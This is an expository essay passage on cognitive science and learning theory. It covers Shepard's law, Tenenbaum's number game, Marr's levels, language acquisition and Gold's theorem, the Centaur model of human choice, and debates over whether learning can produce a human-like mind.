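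Psychological distance is hard to measure. Physical measurements won't do, because two wavelengths of light may look almost alike to a pigeon while two others, no further apart, look like different colours. Shepard used a computer method that places things on a map, putting two things closer together the more readily an animal confuses them. The method assumes that confusion falls as distance grows, but it doesn't assume the shape of the curve, which could have come out straight or bell-shaped. So the argument isn't circular, even though Shepard measured distance from the same confusions he wanted to explain.

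The curve came out close to exponential in twelve data sets from people and pigeons, which covered stimuli such as circles of different sizes, colours and speech sounds. Most of these data were older than the derivation, so they didn't test a prediction. A better test came in 2024, when Raja Marjieh, Tom Griffiths and colleagues reported that the law also holds for photographs of natural objects, which are far more complicated than circles. But the curve is often bell-shaped when people can barely tell things apart. Shepard put this down to errors in perception.

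In 2003 Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi tried to extend Shepard's law by replacing distance on a map with the length of the shortest program that turns one thing into the other, the same measure of simplicity that Solomonoff induction uses. In 2018 Chris Sims used Shannon's theory to derive a similar curve from the limits on how much information a perceiver can take in. If Sims is right, Shepard's curve is correct but may have more than one explanation.

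Shepard's law describes how an ideal learner would generalize, and it also describes real animals well. It doesn't explain how a pigeon's brain produces the curve, and it hasn't led to a machine. To use it, an engineer would first need the map of which things seem alike, and making that map is most of the work of seeing. Similarly, the formula for natural selection can predict how a trait will spread only after somebody has measured its fitness.

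### The number game

Shepard's bird learned from one berry. In the late 1990s, Joshua Tenenbaum studied how people learn from several examples. In his number game, a computer has a rule that picks out some of the numbers from 1 to 100. It shows you a few numbers chosen at random from those that fit the rule, and you judge which others fit.

If the computer shows you 16, the rule could be "even numbers", "powers of two", "numbers near 16" or many others. If it then adds 8, 2 and 64, most people feel sure that the rule is "powers of two", even though all four numbers also fit "even numbers".

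Tenenbaum's explanation is that the examples would be a strange coincidence. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two, counting from 2. A computer that picks at random from the even numbers shows any particular one with probability 1/50, while one that picks from the powers of two shows it with probability 1/6. For four examples, the evidence favors "powers of two" by

(50/6)⁴ ≈ 4,800 to 1

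For 16 alone, the likelihood ratio favors "powers of two" by only about 8 to 1. If your prior made "even numbers" ten times as likely as "powers of two", you would still lean slightly towards "even numbers" after seeing 16. After all four examples, you would favor "powers of two" by about 480 to 1.

The model judges a new number by adding up the probabilities of all the rules that the number fits. After one example, many rules remain plausible, so many numbers get middling ratings. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the model gives 4 and 32 probabilities near 1 and almost all other numbers probabilities near 0. People's ratings followed the same pattern. When the examples were 16, 23, 19 and 20, people and the model both accepted nearby numbers, whether odd or even. The same formula therefore produced both rule-following and judgment by similarity, which earlier psychologists had often treated as separate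 abilities.

The formula alone doesn't explain which rule people choose. "Powers of two except 32" covers five numbers and "powers of two" covers six, so the four examples favor the first rule by (6/5)⁴, or about 2 to 1. People ignore it because it seems silly, which means that they give it a very low prior. Tenenbaum had to build that judgement into the model by giving it a few dozen arithmetical rules that people find natural, along with all 5,050 unbroken ranges such as "16 to 23". His theory explains how people choose among ideas they already have, but it leaves unanswered Deutsch's question about where new ideas come from.

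The same reasoning led to predictions about how children learn words. If you point at a Dalmatian and say "fep", the word could mean Dalmatians or dogs in general. If you point at three Dalmatians, "dogs" becomes a poor guess, because if one dog in ten were a Dalmatian, three random dogs would all be Dalmatians once in a thousand times. In 2007 Fei Xu and Tenenbaum found that adults and young children narrow the meaning in this way. Another group then argued that the effect depended on showing the three examples at once. Molly Lewis and Michael Frank ran 12 experiments with 600 people and reported in 2018 that the effect didn't depend on this, though the order of the questions mattered.

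In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum used this approach to build a program that learns a new handwritten character from a single example by working out which pen strokes could have produced it. When asked to find another copy of the character among 20 candidates, it made mistakes 3.3 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent for people. A standard deep network of the time made more mistakes than either. But the program is specialised. The researchers built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes and that strokes have parts, and the program learned from other alphabets how people usually draw them, none of which helps with faces or sentences.

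### Whether these are laws of thought

Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Princeton who has worked with Tenenbaum since the number game, thinks results like these are the start of a science of the mind comparable to physics. His 2026 book *The Laws of Thought* covers three kinds of mathematics that people have used to describe thinking: logic, neural networks and probability. He sees them as complementary. For example, probability shows what a learner should conclude from limited evidence, and a neural network can show how a brain might reach that conclusion.

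If Griffiths is right, some of the equations are already known and explain something about people, so premise 4 of the original argument, that nobody understands human thinking well, is too pessimistic.

Shepard's law has the best claim to being called a law because it is short, applies to several species and many kinds of perception, and follows from a simple argument. The case for prediction error is weaker while researchers disagree about which error, if any, dopamine signals. For the number game, the law would be Bayes' theorem, but two people with different priors can follow it and reach opposite conclusions. Nobody knows how to write down everything a person brings to a new problem. Griffiths could fairly reply that Newton's laws don't specify where the planets started either, but astronomers can describe a planet's starting position and velocity with six numbers.

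Griffiths's own research suggests that some laws of thought may be complicated. In 2021 he, Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected people's choices in about 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than earlier studies had used, and trained neural networks to predict them. The networks predicted the choices better than well-known theories that each use a short formula. In the best theory the researchers could extract, people weigh money and risk differently depending on the gamble, which makes it less like a law of physics than the older formulas were.

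Griffiths has also tried to connect these theories to machines. In a 2025 paper, he and Tom McCoy defined a prior over simple artificial languages, generated many languages from it, and trained a neural network on them until it could learn a new one from a few examples. The network had in effect absorbed the prior, and it could then learn from ordinary English text at a scale the original Bayesian model couldn't have handled. The researchers had used a theory of how people learn to build a machine that learns, but they had to choose the prior themselves, and it covered only some of what a child brings to learning a language.

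## What a theory of learning would leave unexplained about humans

If Griffiths succeeds, psychologists will be able to calculate what a good learner should conclude from any evidence. They will still have to find out how people reach their conclusions, and why people want to learn some things and not others.

### Two ways to add

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that a full explanation of a mind has to cover three things: what problem the mind solves and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. Psychologists call these Marr's levels.

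A perfect description of addition gives no reason to expect a person to use one procedure for it rather than another. To add 47 and 38, you can work in columns. Adding 7 and 8 gives 15, so you write 5 and carry 1. Then 4, 3 and the carried 1 make 8, which gives 85. You can also start at 47 and count up 38 times. Both procedures give the right total for every pair of whole numbers.

The procedures differ in how long they take and how they go wrong. For 4,700 + 3,800, adding by columns takes four steps instead of two, while counting takes 3,800 steps instead of 38. Forgetting to carry gives 75 for 47 + 38, while losing count gives 84 or 86. In 1972 Guy Groen and John Parkman timed six-year-olds to work out how they add. Each extra unit in the smaller number added about 0.4 seconds, whichever number came first, so the children were probably starting from the larger number and counting up. Adults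 needed only about 0.02 seconds more per unit. Nobody counts that fast, so they were probably remembering most of the answers.

You can't infer the physical parts from the procedure either, because paper, gears, silicon and brain cells can all carry out column addition. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about sorting a list, which brains, computers, water pipes or a group of people could do by many methods. Ten methods and five materials would give 50 possible explanations of the same sorted list.

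Shepard's law and the number game are mainly about Marr's first question. The argument over dopamine is about the other two, so a theory of the ideal learner could be complete without settling it.

### What a learner needs to become a person

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a click at every lick. They then gave some of the rats electric shocks and made others ill. Afterwards, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but not the light and click, while those that had been shocked did the opposite.

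The Rescorla-Wagner equation can't easily explain this. In its full version, the learning rate is one number for the cue multiplied by another for the outcome, so if the flavour is the more noticeable cue, the rats should learn more about it in both cases. The rats seem to have been born expecting food to cause illness, which natural selection could have favoured because food often does.

A learner also has to want something, but AIXI's formula doesn't specify what, so somebody else has to choose the reward. Psychologists have sometimes guessed wrongly about what animals find rewarding. Many once thought that infants become attached to their mothers because mothers feed them. In 1958 Harry Harlow reported that infant monkeys spent most of their time clinging to a cloth-covered dummy, even when only a bare wire dummy gave milk. Knowing exactly how rewards change behaviour would not have been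 enough to predict this.

What an animal learns also depends on how it moves its body. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein harnessed kittens in pairs, so that one walked around and pulled the other along in a small gondola. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the walker learned to put out its paws as a surface came closer. The passenger learned to do so later, once it could walk around freely in the light. A theory based only on what the kittens saw would not explain why the walker learned first.

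A theory of learning would also leave unexplained what a person picks up from other people. Children who practise on an abacus for years learn to add by picturing the beads. When Michael Frank and David Barner tested abacus users in India, they found that a distracting verbal task disrupted them less than it disrupted untrained adults. So even the procedure someone uses for a simple sum can depend on where they went to school, and nobody could work out from a general theory of learning that abacuses exist.

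### How much the genes supply

Researchers disagree about how much of the human mind is innate. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that people learn nearly all their mental abilities. On this view, genes supply the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold almost the opposite view, known as evolved modularity. They describe the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", each of which solves a problem our ancestors faced, such as recognising faces or avoiding predators.

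The best evidence for the universal learner comes from experiments in which researchers redirected the nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. In 2000 they reported that cells there had come to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and that the ferrets used this region to see. The ferrets saw less well than normal, though the essay suggests that crude surgery may be the reason. The essay also describes blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which they process mainly with cortex that sighted people use for vision.

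But particular brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everybody. One patch responds strongly to faces, and in 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found that it also responds when people who have been blind from birth feel a model of a face. Those people can't have developed the patch by looking at faces.

But in 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without ever seeing a face didn't develop the normal face patches. And a region can be in the same place across people without being an evolved module. Readers of every script use roughly the same patch of cortex for written words, yet writing is only about 5,000 years old, far too recent for evolution to have built a module for it. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. A region's connections at five predicted where the reading patch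 would later be.

The simplest explanation of this is that genes lay down the main connections and experience determines much of what each region does with them. That favors the universal learner as an account of the cortex. The universal learner explains what people want less well, since even the essay describes the reward system as innate and "somewhat complicated". Kosoy's remark that a human brain is one arbitrary point in the space of minds would still hold if the cortex ran a single algorithm, because someone would have to describe the rewards and wiring that make a brain human.

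### What a child needs to learn a language

Language is a good test because children learn it reliably, and a theorem seems to show that they couldn't learn it without help from their genes.

In 1967 E. Mark Gold imagined a learner that hears the sentences of a language one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, with every sentence appearing at least once. After each one, the learner guesses which language it is hearing, and it succeeds if it eventually guesses right and never changes its guess. Gold proved that no learner can succeed with every language in a family that contains all the finite languages (those with finitely many sentences) and at least one infinite language.

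Suppose a parent is teaching a child an infinite language whose sentences are "ha", "ha ha", "ha ha ha" and so on. The parent says only "ha" until the child guesses that "ha" is the whole language. The child must eventually guess this, or it could never learn the language that consists only of "ha". The parent then starts saying "ha ha" as well, until the child guesses that there are exactly two sentences, then adds a third, and so on. The child keeps changing its guess forever and never settles on the infinite language, even though it eventually hears every sentence in it.

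Gold's result shows that a child who hears only correct sentences couldn't learn every possible language under every possible way of presenting it. Many people have taken this as proof of an innate grammar, but the restriction need not be about grammar. Gold suggested three possible explanations for how children still learn: there may be fewer possible human languages than linguists thought, parents may correct children in ways nobody had noticed, or there may be limits on the order in which children hear sentences.

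Gold's parent also tries to mislead the child, which real parents seldom do. Suppose the parent instead says "ha" and flips a coin after each one to decide whether to add another. If the language is infinite, the chance that the child's first 20 sentences are all a single "ha" is about one in a million, so the absence of longer sentences is strong evidence that the language is finite. In 1969 James Horning proved that a learner who reasons about probabilities in this way can learn a broad family of grammars from correct sentences alone. Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi reached a similar result in 2007 using Solomonoff's uncomputable prior.

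So the theorem doesn't settle how much is innate. Comparing children with language models might help. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children can acquire a language from less than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text and still do worse than people on many tests. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words. A child who heard 10 million words a year would need 100,000 years to hear that many.

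The BabyLM Challenge is a contest to narrow this gap. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *[Call for Papers] The 2nd BabyLM Challenge*, set limits of 10 million and 100 million words for its second round. In the first round, in 2023, the winning design scored higher on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions of words. The best of the 31 entries in the 2024 round was a hybrid that learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Entries that used more computation generally scored higher. No entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models.

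These results weaken the claim that nobody could learn grammar from so few words without an innate grammar. They don't show that children learn as the models do. Entrants could train their models on the same text any number of times until 2025, when the organisers set a limit of ten passes, and much of the text was written for adults. The tests also covered only part of what a child can do with language.

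Another old argument for innate grammar is that a general learner would pick up languages that are impossible for humans as easily as real ones. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small language models on English and on altered versions of it, including one that put a marker exactly four words after each verb. The models learned normal English best. Perhaps some of what linguists attribute to an innate grammar comes from more general limits on learning. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, think such models can inform linguistics but can't replace it, since researchers need its concepts to describe what a model has learned.

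Deaf children in Nicaragua invented a sign language after new schools began bringing hundreds of them together in the late 1970s. They had no common sign language when they arrived, and their teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish and lip-reading. Younger children made the new language more systematic than the signing they had learned from. A model trained on no text writes nonsense, but these children created a language with far less language to learn from than a hearing child has. They must have brought something of their own, whether that was grammar, a strong wish to communicate, or both.

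### Whether a Bayesian model could be wrong

If so much depends on what a learner starts with, psychologists need a way to find out what that is. Critics say Bayesian psychologists, such as Tenenbaum and Griffiths, can choose whatever prior makes the model fit the data.

A psychologist can make any answer a volunteer gives agree with Bayes' theorem by choosing what to assume she believed beforehand. Suppose some evidence favors one explanation over another by 20 to 1. If the volunteer ends up thinking the two are equally likely, the psychologist can say she started out 20 to 1 against the first explanation. If she ends up at 100 to 1 in favor of it, the psychologist can say she started at 5 to 1 in favor.

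In 2011 Matt Jones and Bradley Love called the extreme version of this approach "Bayesian Fundamentalism". They complained that it explains behaviour purely as the best response to the environment, with hardly any attention to how the mind or brain produces it. The explanation then depends mostly on the model's assumptions, and nothing about real brains limits what those assumptions can be. In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis compared the models to Kipling's *Just So Stories*. They said that modellers adjust the priors, the likelihoods and the penalties for mistakes after seeing the data, and seldom check whether a simpler non-Bayesian model would fit just as well.

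Griffiths, Chater and two colleagues replied that the critics had confused a framework with a theory. An experiment can refute a particular model with a particular prior, but it can't refute Bayesian statistics any more than it can refute calculus. They were using ideal solutions to learn about the problems that people solve, and they denied believing that people's minds were optimal.

That is a fair reply as long as something determines the prior. In the example, suppose the psychologist has inferred that the volunteer started at odds of 1 to 20. The psychologist can then show her a second piece of evidence, independent of the first and equally strong. The model predicts that she will move from even odds to 20 to 1, or about 95 percent. If she moves to 60 percent, the model is wrong, unless the psychologist changes something else to save it.

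Researchers can also measure priors from real-world records. In 2006 Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how much a film would earn in total, given its earnings so far, or how long a man would live, given his current age. They calculated the best answers from records of films and lifespans. People's typical answers were close to the best ones for most questions, although they overestimated how long pharaohs reigned. Because the priors came from records, the researchers couldn't have chosen them to fit people's answers.

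But Michael Mozer and colleagues showed in 2008 that the averages would look much the same if each person remembered only a couple of films or a couple of old men and guessed from those. The Bayesian model could therefore be right about what problem people were solving even if nobody solved it the way the model does. Bowers and Davis were right to ask for such comparisons.

### Predicting people without a theory

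Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, instead trained a language model to predict what people would do. They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote them out as text. They then adjusted Meta's Llama 3.1 to predict the choices and called the result Centaur. This added only 0.15 percent to the model's number of weights and took about five days on a single chip.

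Centaur's developers trained it on data from 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Its average score was equivalent to giving each choice a person actually made a probability of about 64 percent. The figure was 57 percent for existing psychological models, each designed for a particular kind of task, and 56 percent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one comparison.

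The comparison somewhat favors Centaur, because the researchers used the same settings in each specialised model for all participants, whereas Centaur could adjust to each person based on their earlier choices in the session. Its results on new experiments are more convincing. One task in its training data had people travel by spaceship to look for treasure. When the researchers tested Centaur on people who had played a version with magic carpets instead, it still did better than a model designed for the task. It also improved on Llama at predicting answers to logic problems, a subject they had kept out of its training, but only from about 15 to 19 percent.

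Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, think Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a model of behaviour that leaves cognition out. *Centaur: A model without a theory* values the collection of experiments but disputes the claims made for the model. Bowers, who had criticised the Bayesians for fitting too much, also tested Centaur. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that the model's short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike people's. It could repeat lists of up to 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven.

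That result suggests that Centaur gets its answers differently from people, as a machine that adds in columns differs from a child who counts. This wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted predictions. Musslick (2025) compares the hope for such a model with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists find AlphaFold extremely useful even though it doesn't explain how a protein folds. Musslick and his colleagues concluded that Centaur wasn't yet reliable enough to replace human volunteers, because it predicts people's next choices well but drifts from human behaviour when it has to produce a whole session by itself. Binz's group, however, had found a good match in the three tasks where they tried this.

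Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step, and they give an example of how it might help develop one. In an experiment they reanalysed, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had approved each one. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the explanation that people pick the product with more approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This fitted the choices better than the original researchers' explanations, but not as well as Centaur.

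The group looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the rule didn't. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a better expert liked it. The group replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two scores. The first counts all approvals equally, and the second gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from best to worst. If only the best expert approves product A and only the two worst approve product B, B leads by 2 to 1 on the first score, but A leads by 1 to 0.375 on the second. A person who gives the second score 70 percent of the weight rates A at 1 and B at about 0.86, and picks A. The new formula fitted the data as well as Centaur and is easy to understand.

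A model without a theory can still be useful, as Centaur was here. It didn't explain people's choices, but the researchers used it to find that something about them was still unexplained. The formula it led them to covers one kind of choice by fewer than 100 people, and somebody would need timings or other evidence to show that people actually weigh the two scores.

Centaur was also trained only on experiments that can be written as text. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) describes a study in which people judged a moral dilemma about a runaway trolley very differently in virtual reality than when they read about it. A model trained only on responses to the written version would probably mispredict people's judgments in virtual reality. The paper is still more hopeful than Centaur's critics, and argues that AI progress can help psychologists build theories of behaviour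 in natural settings.

### An argument that learning can't produce a human-like mind

van Rooij and colleagues think projects like Centaur can't succeed, however much data they use. They claim to prove that making a human-like mind by learning from examples of human behaviour is intractable.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She wants a program, no longer than some limit, that does slightly better than chance:

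probability of a human-like response ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

|B| is the number of possible behaviours, |Bₛ| is the number that a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, though not too fast. If there are ten possible behaviours and two of them are human-like, chance is 20 percent and the program only has to do a little better. It seems a very low bar. The proof that she can't reliably clear it goes like this:

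1. Take a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. You get examples of strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. You have to say which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.
3. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her own problem. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
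4. Run the method several times and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best one clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts step 2. So Dr. Ingenia has no such method.

The claim in step 2 that the problem is intractable rests on an assumption. Hirahara showed that a fast method for this problem would lead to fast methods for a huge family of famously hard problems. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such methods exist for that family, but nobody has proved it.

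van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any human-like AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human in casual tests and fails in careful ones. They also reject what they call makeism, the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it. In their view, psychologists can learn a great deal by treating thinking as computation without trying to build anything, for instance by discarding theories that would require a brain to solve intractable problems.

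Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to step 3. The strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern, while human behaviour follows particular ones. For example, people who play chess mostly make legal moves. A method might learn human behaviour quickly but be useless on arbitrary strings, in which case step 4 wouldn't work.

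He shows that something must be wrong with the proof by applying it to other tasks. Nothing in it depends on the data being about people, so it would apply equally to labelling the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. It would even apply to deciding whether a picture is darker or lighter than a medium grey, which is easy to learn. Similarly, filling in sudoku grids becomes intractable in general as the grids get bigger, but a huge grid with one empty square is easy to complete.

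Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, though he doesn't claim to have proved that learning a human-like mind is feasible. He says repairing the proof would require a precise definition of human-like behaviour and an argument that the particular patterns in that behaviour are hard to learn even for a method that suits them. Convolutional networks suit photographs, but nobody knows whether any method suits human behaviour equally well.

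Children offer some evidence that it does, since they come to behave like the people around them within about 20 years. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that a child starts with a human brain, and that no engineer can find such a good starting point. Their claim about engineers may be true, but their theorem doesn't show it.

*Intractability in cognitive science* (2025) describes a related paper on Marr's levels, in which Patricia Rich, Ronald de Haan, Todd Wareham and van Rooij argue that working out people's mental processes from their behaviour is intractable, even with perfect data. If this is another result about the worst case, easier cases may still be tractable. For example, Groen and Parkman made a good guess about how children add by timing them on small sums.

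### Which questions about people it would answer

Premise 2 is that knowing the equations of general intelligence would also mean understanding human thinking. Whether this is true depends on which questions about people you want to answer.

A good theory of learning could explain why people learn more from surprises, why three examples can teach more than one example does, and why nobody could learn a language without some expectations about it. A psychologist could use it to work out how much a given piece of evidence should change somebody's mind, and therefore when a person's reaction needs a special explanation. It might also rule out some theories of the mind because no brain could do the calculations they require.

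A theory of learning wouldn't by itself explain why an infant wants to cling to something soft, or why one ten-year-old adds by counting and another by picturing beads. A doctor couldn't learn from it which cells a stroke had damaged or which abilities the patient had lost. The theory might describe how fears form and fade, but you would still have to ask a neighbour who is terrified of dogs what happened to her.

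A defender of premise 2 could include the human reward system, the wiring at birth, the procedures people use and the effects of having hands in the equations. That would make the premise true, but the equations would then describe human intelligence, and most of them would be no use for describing an octopus or a language model. Equations for intelligence in general have to leave those details out, which makes premise 2 false for most of what people want to know about each other.
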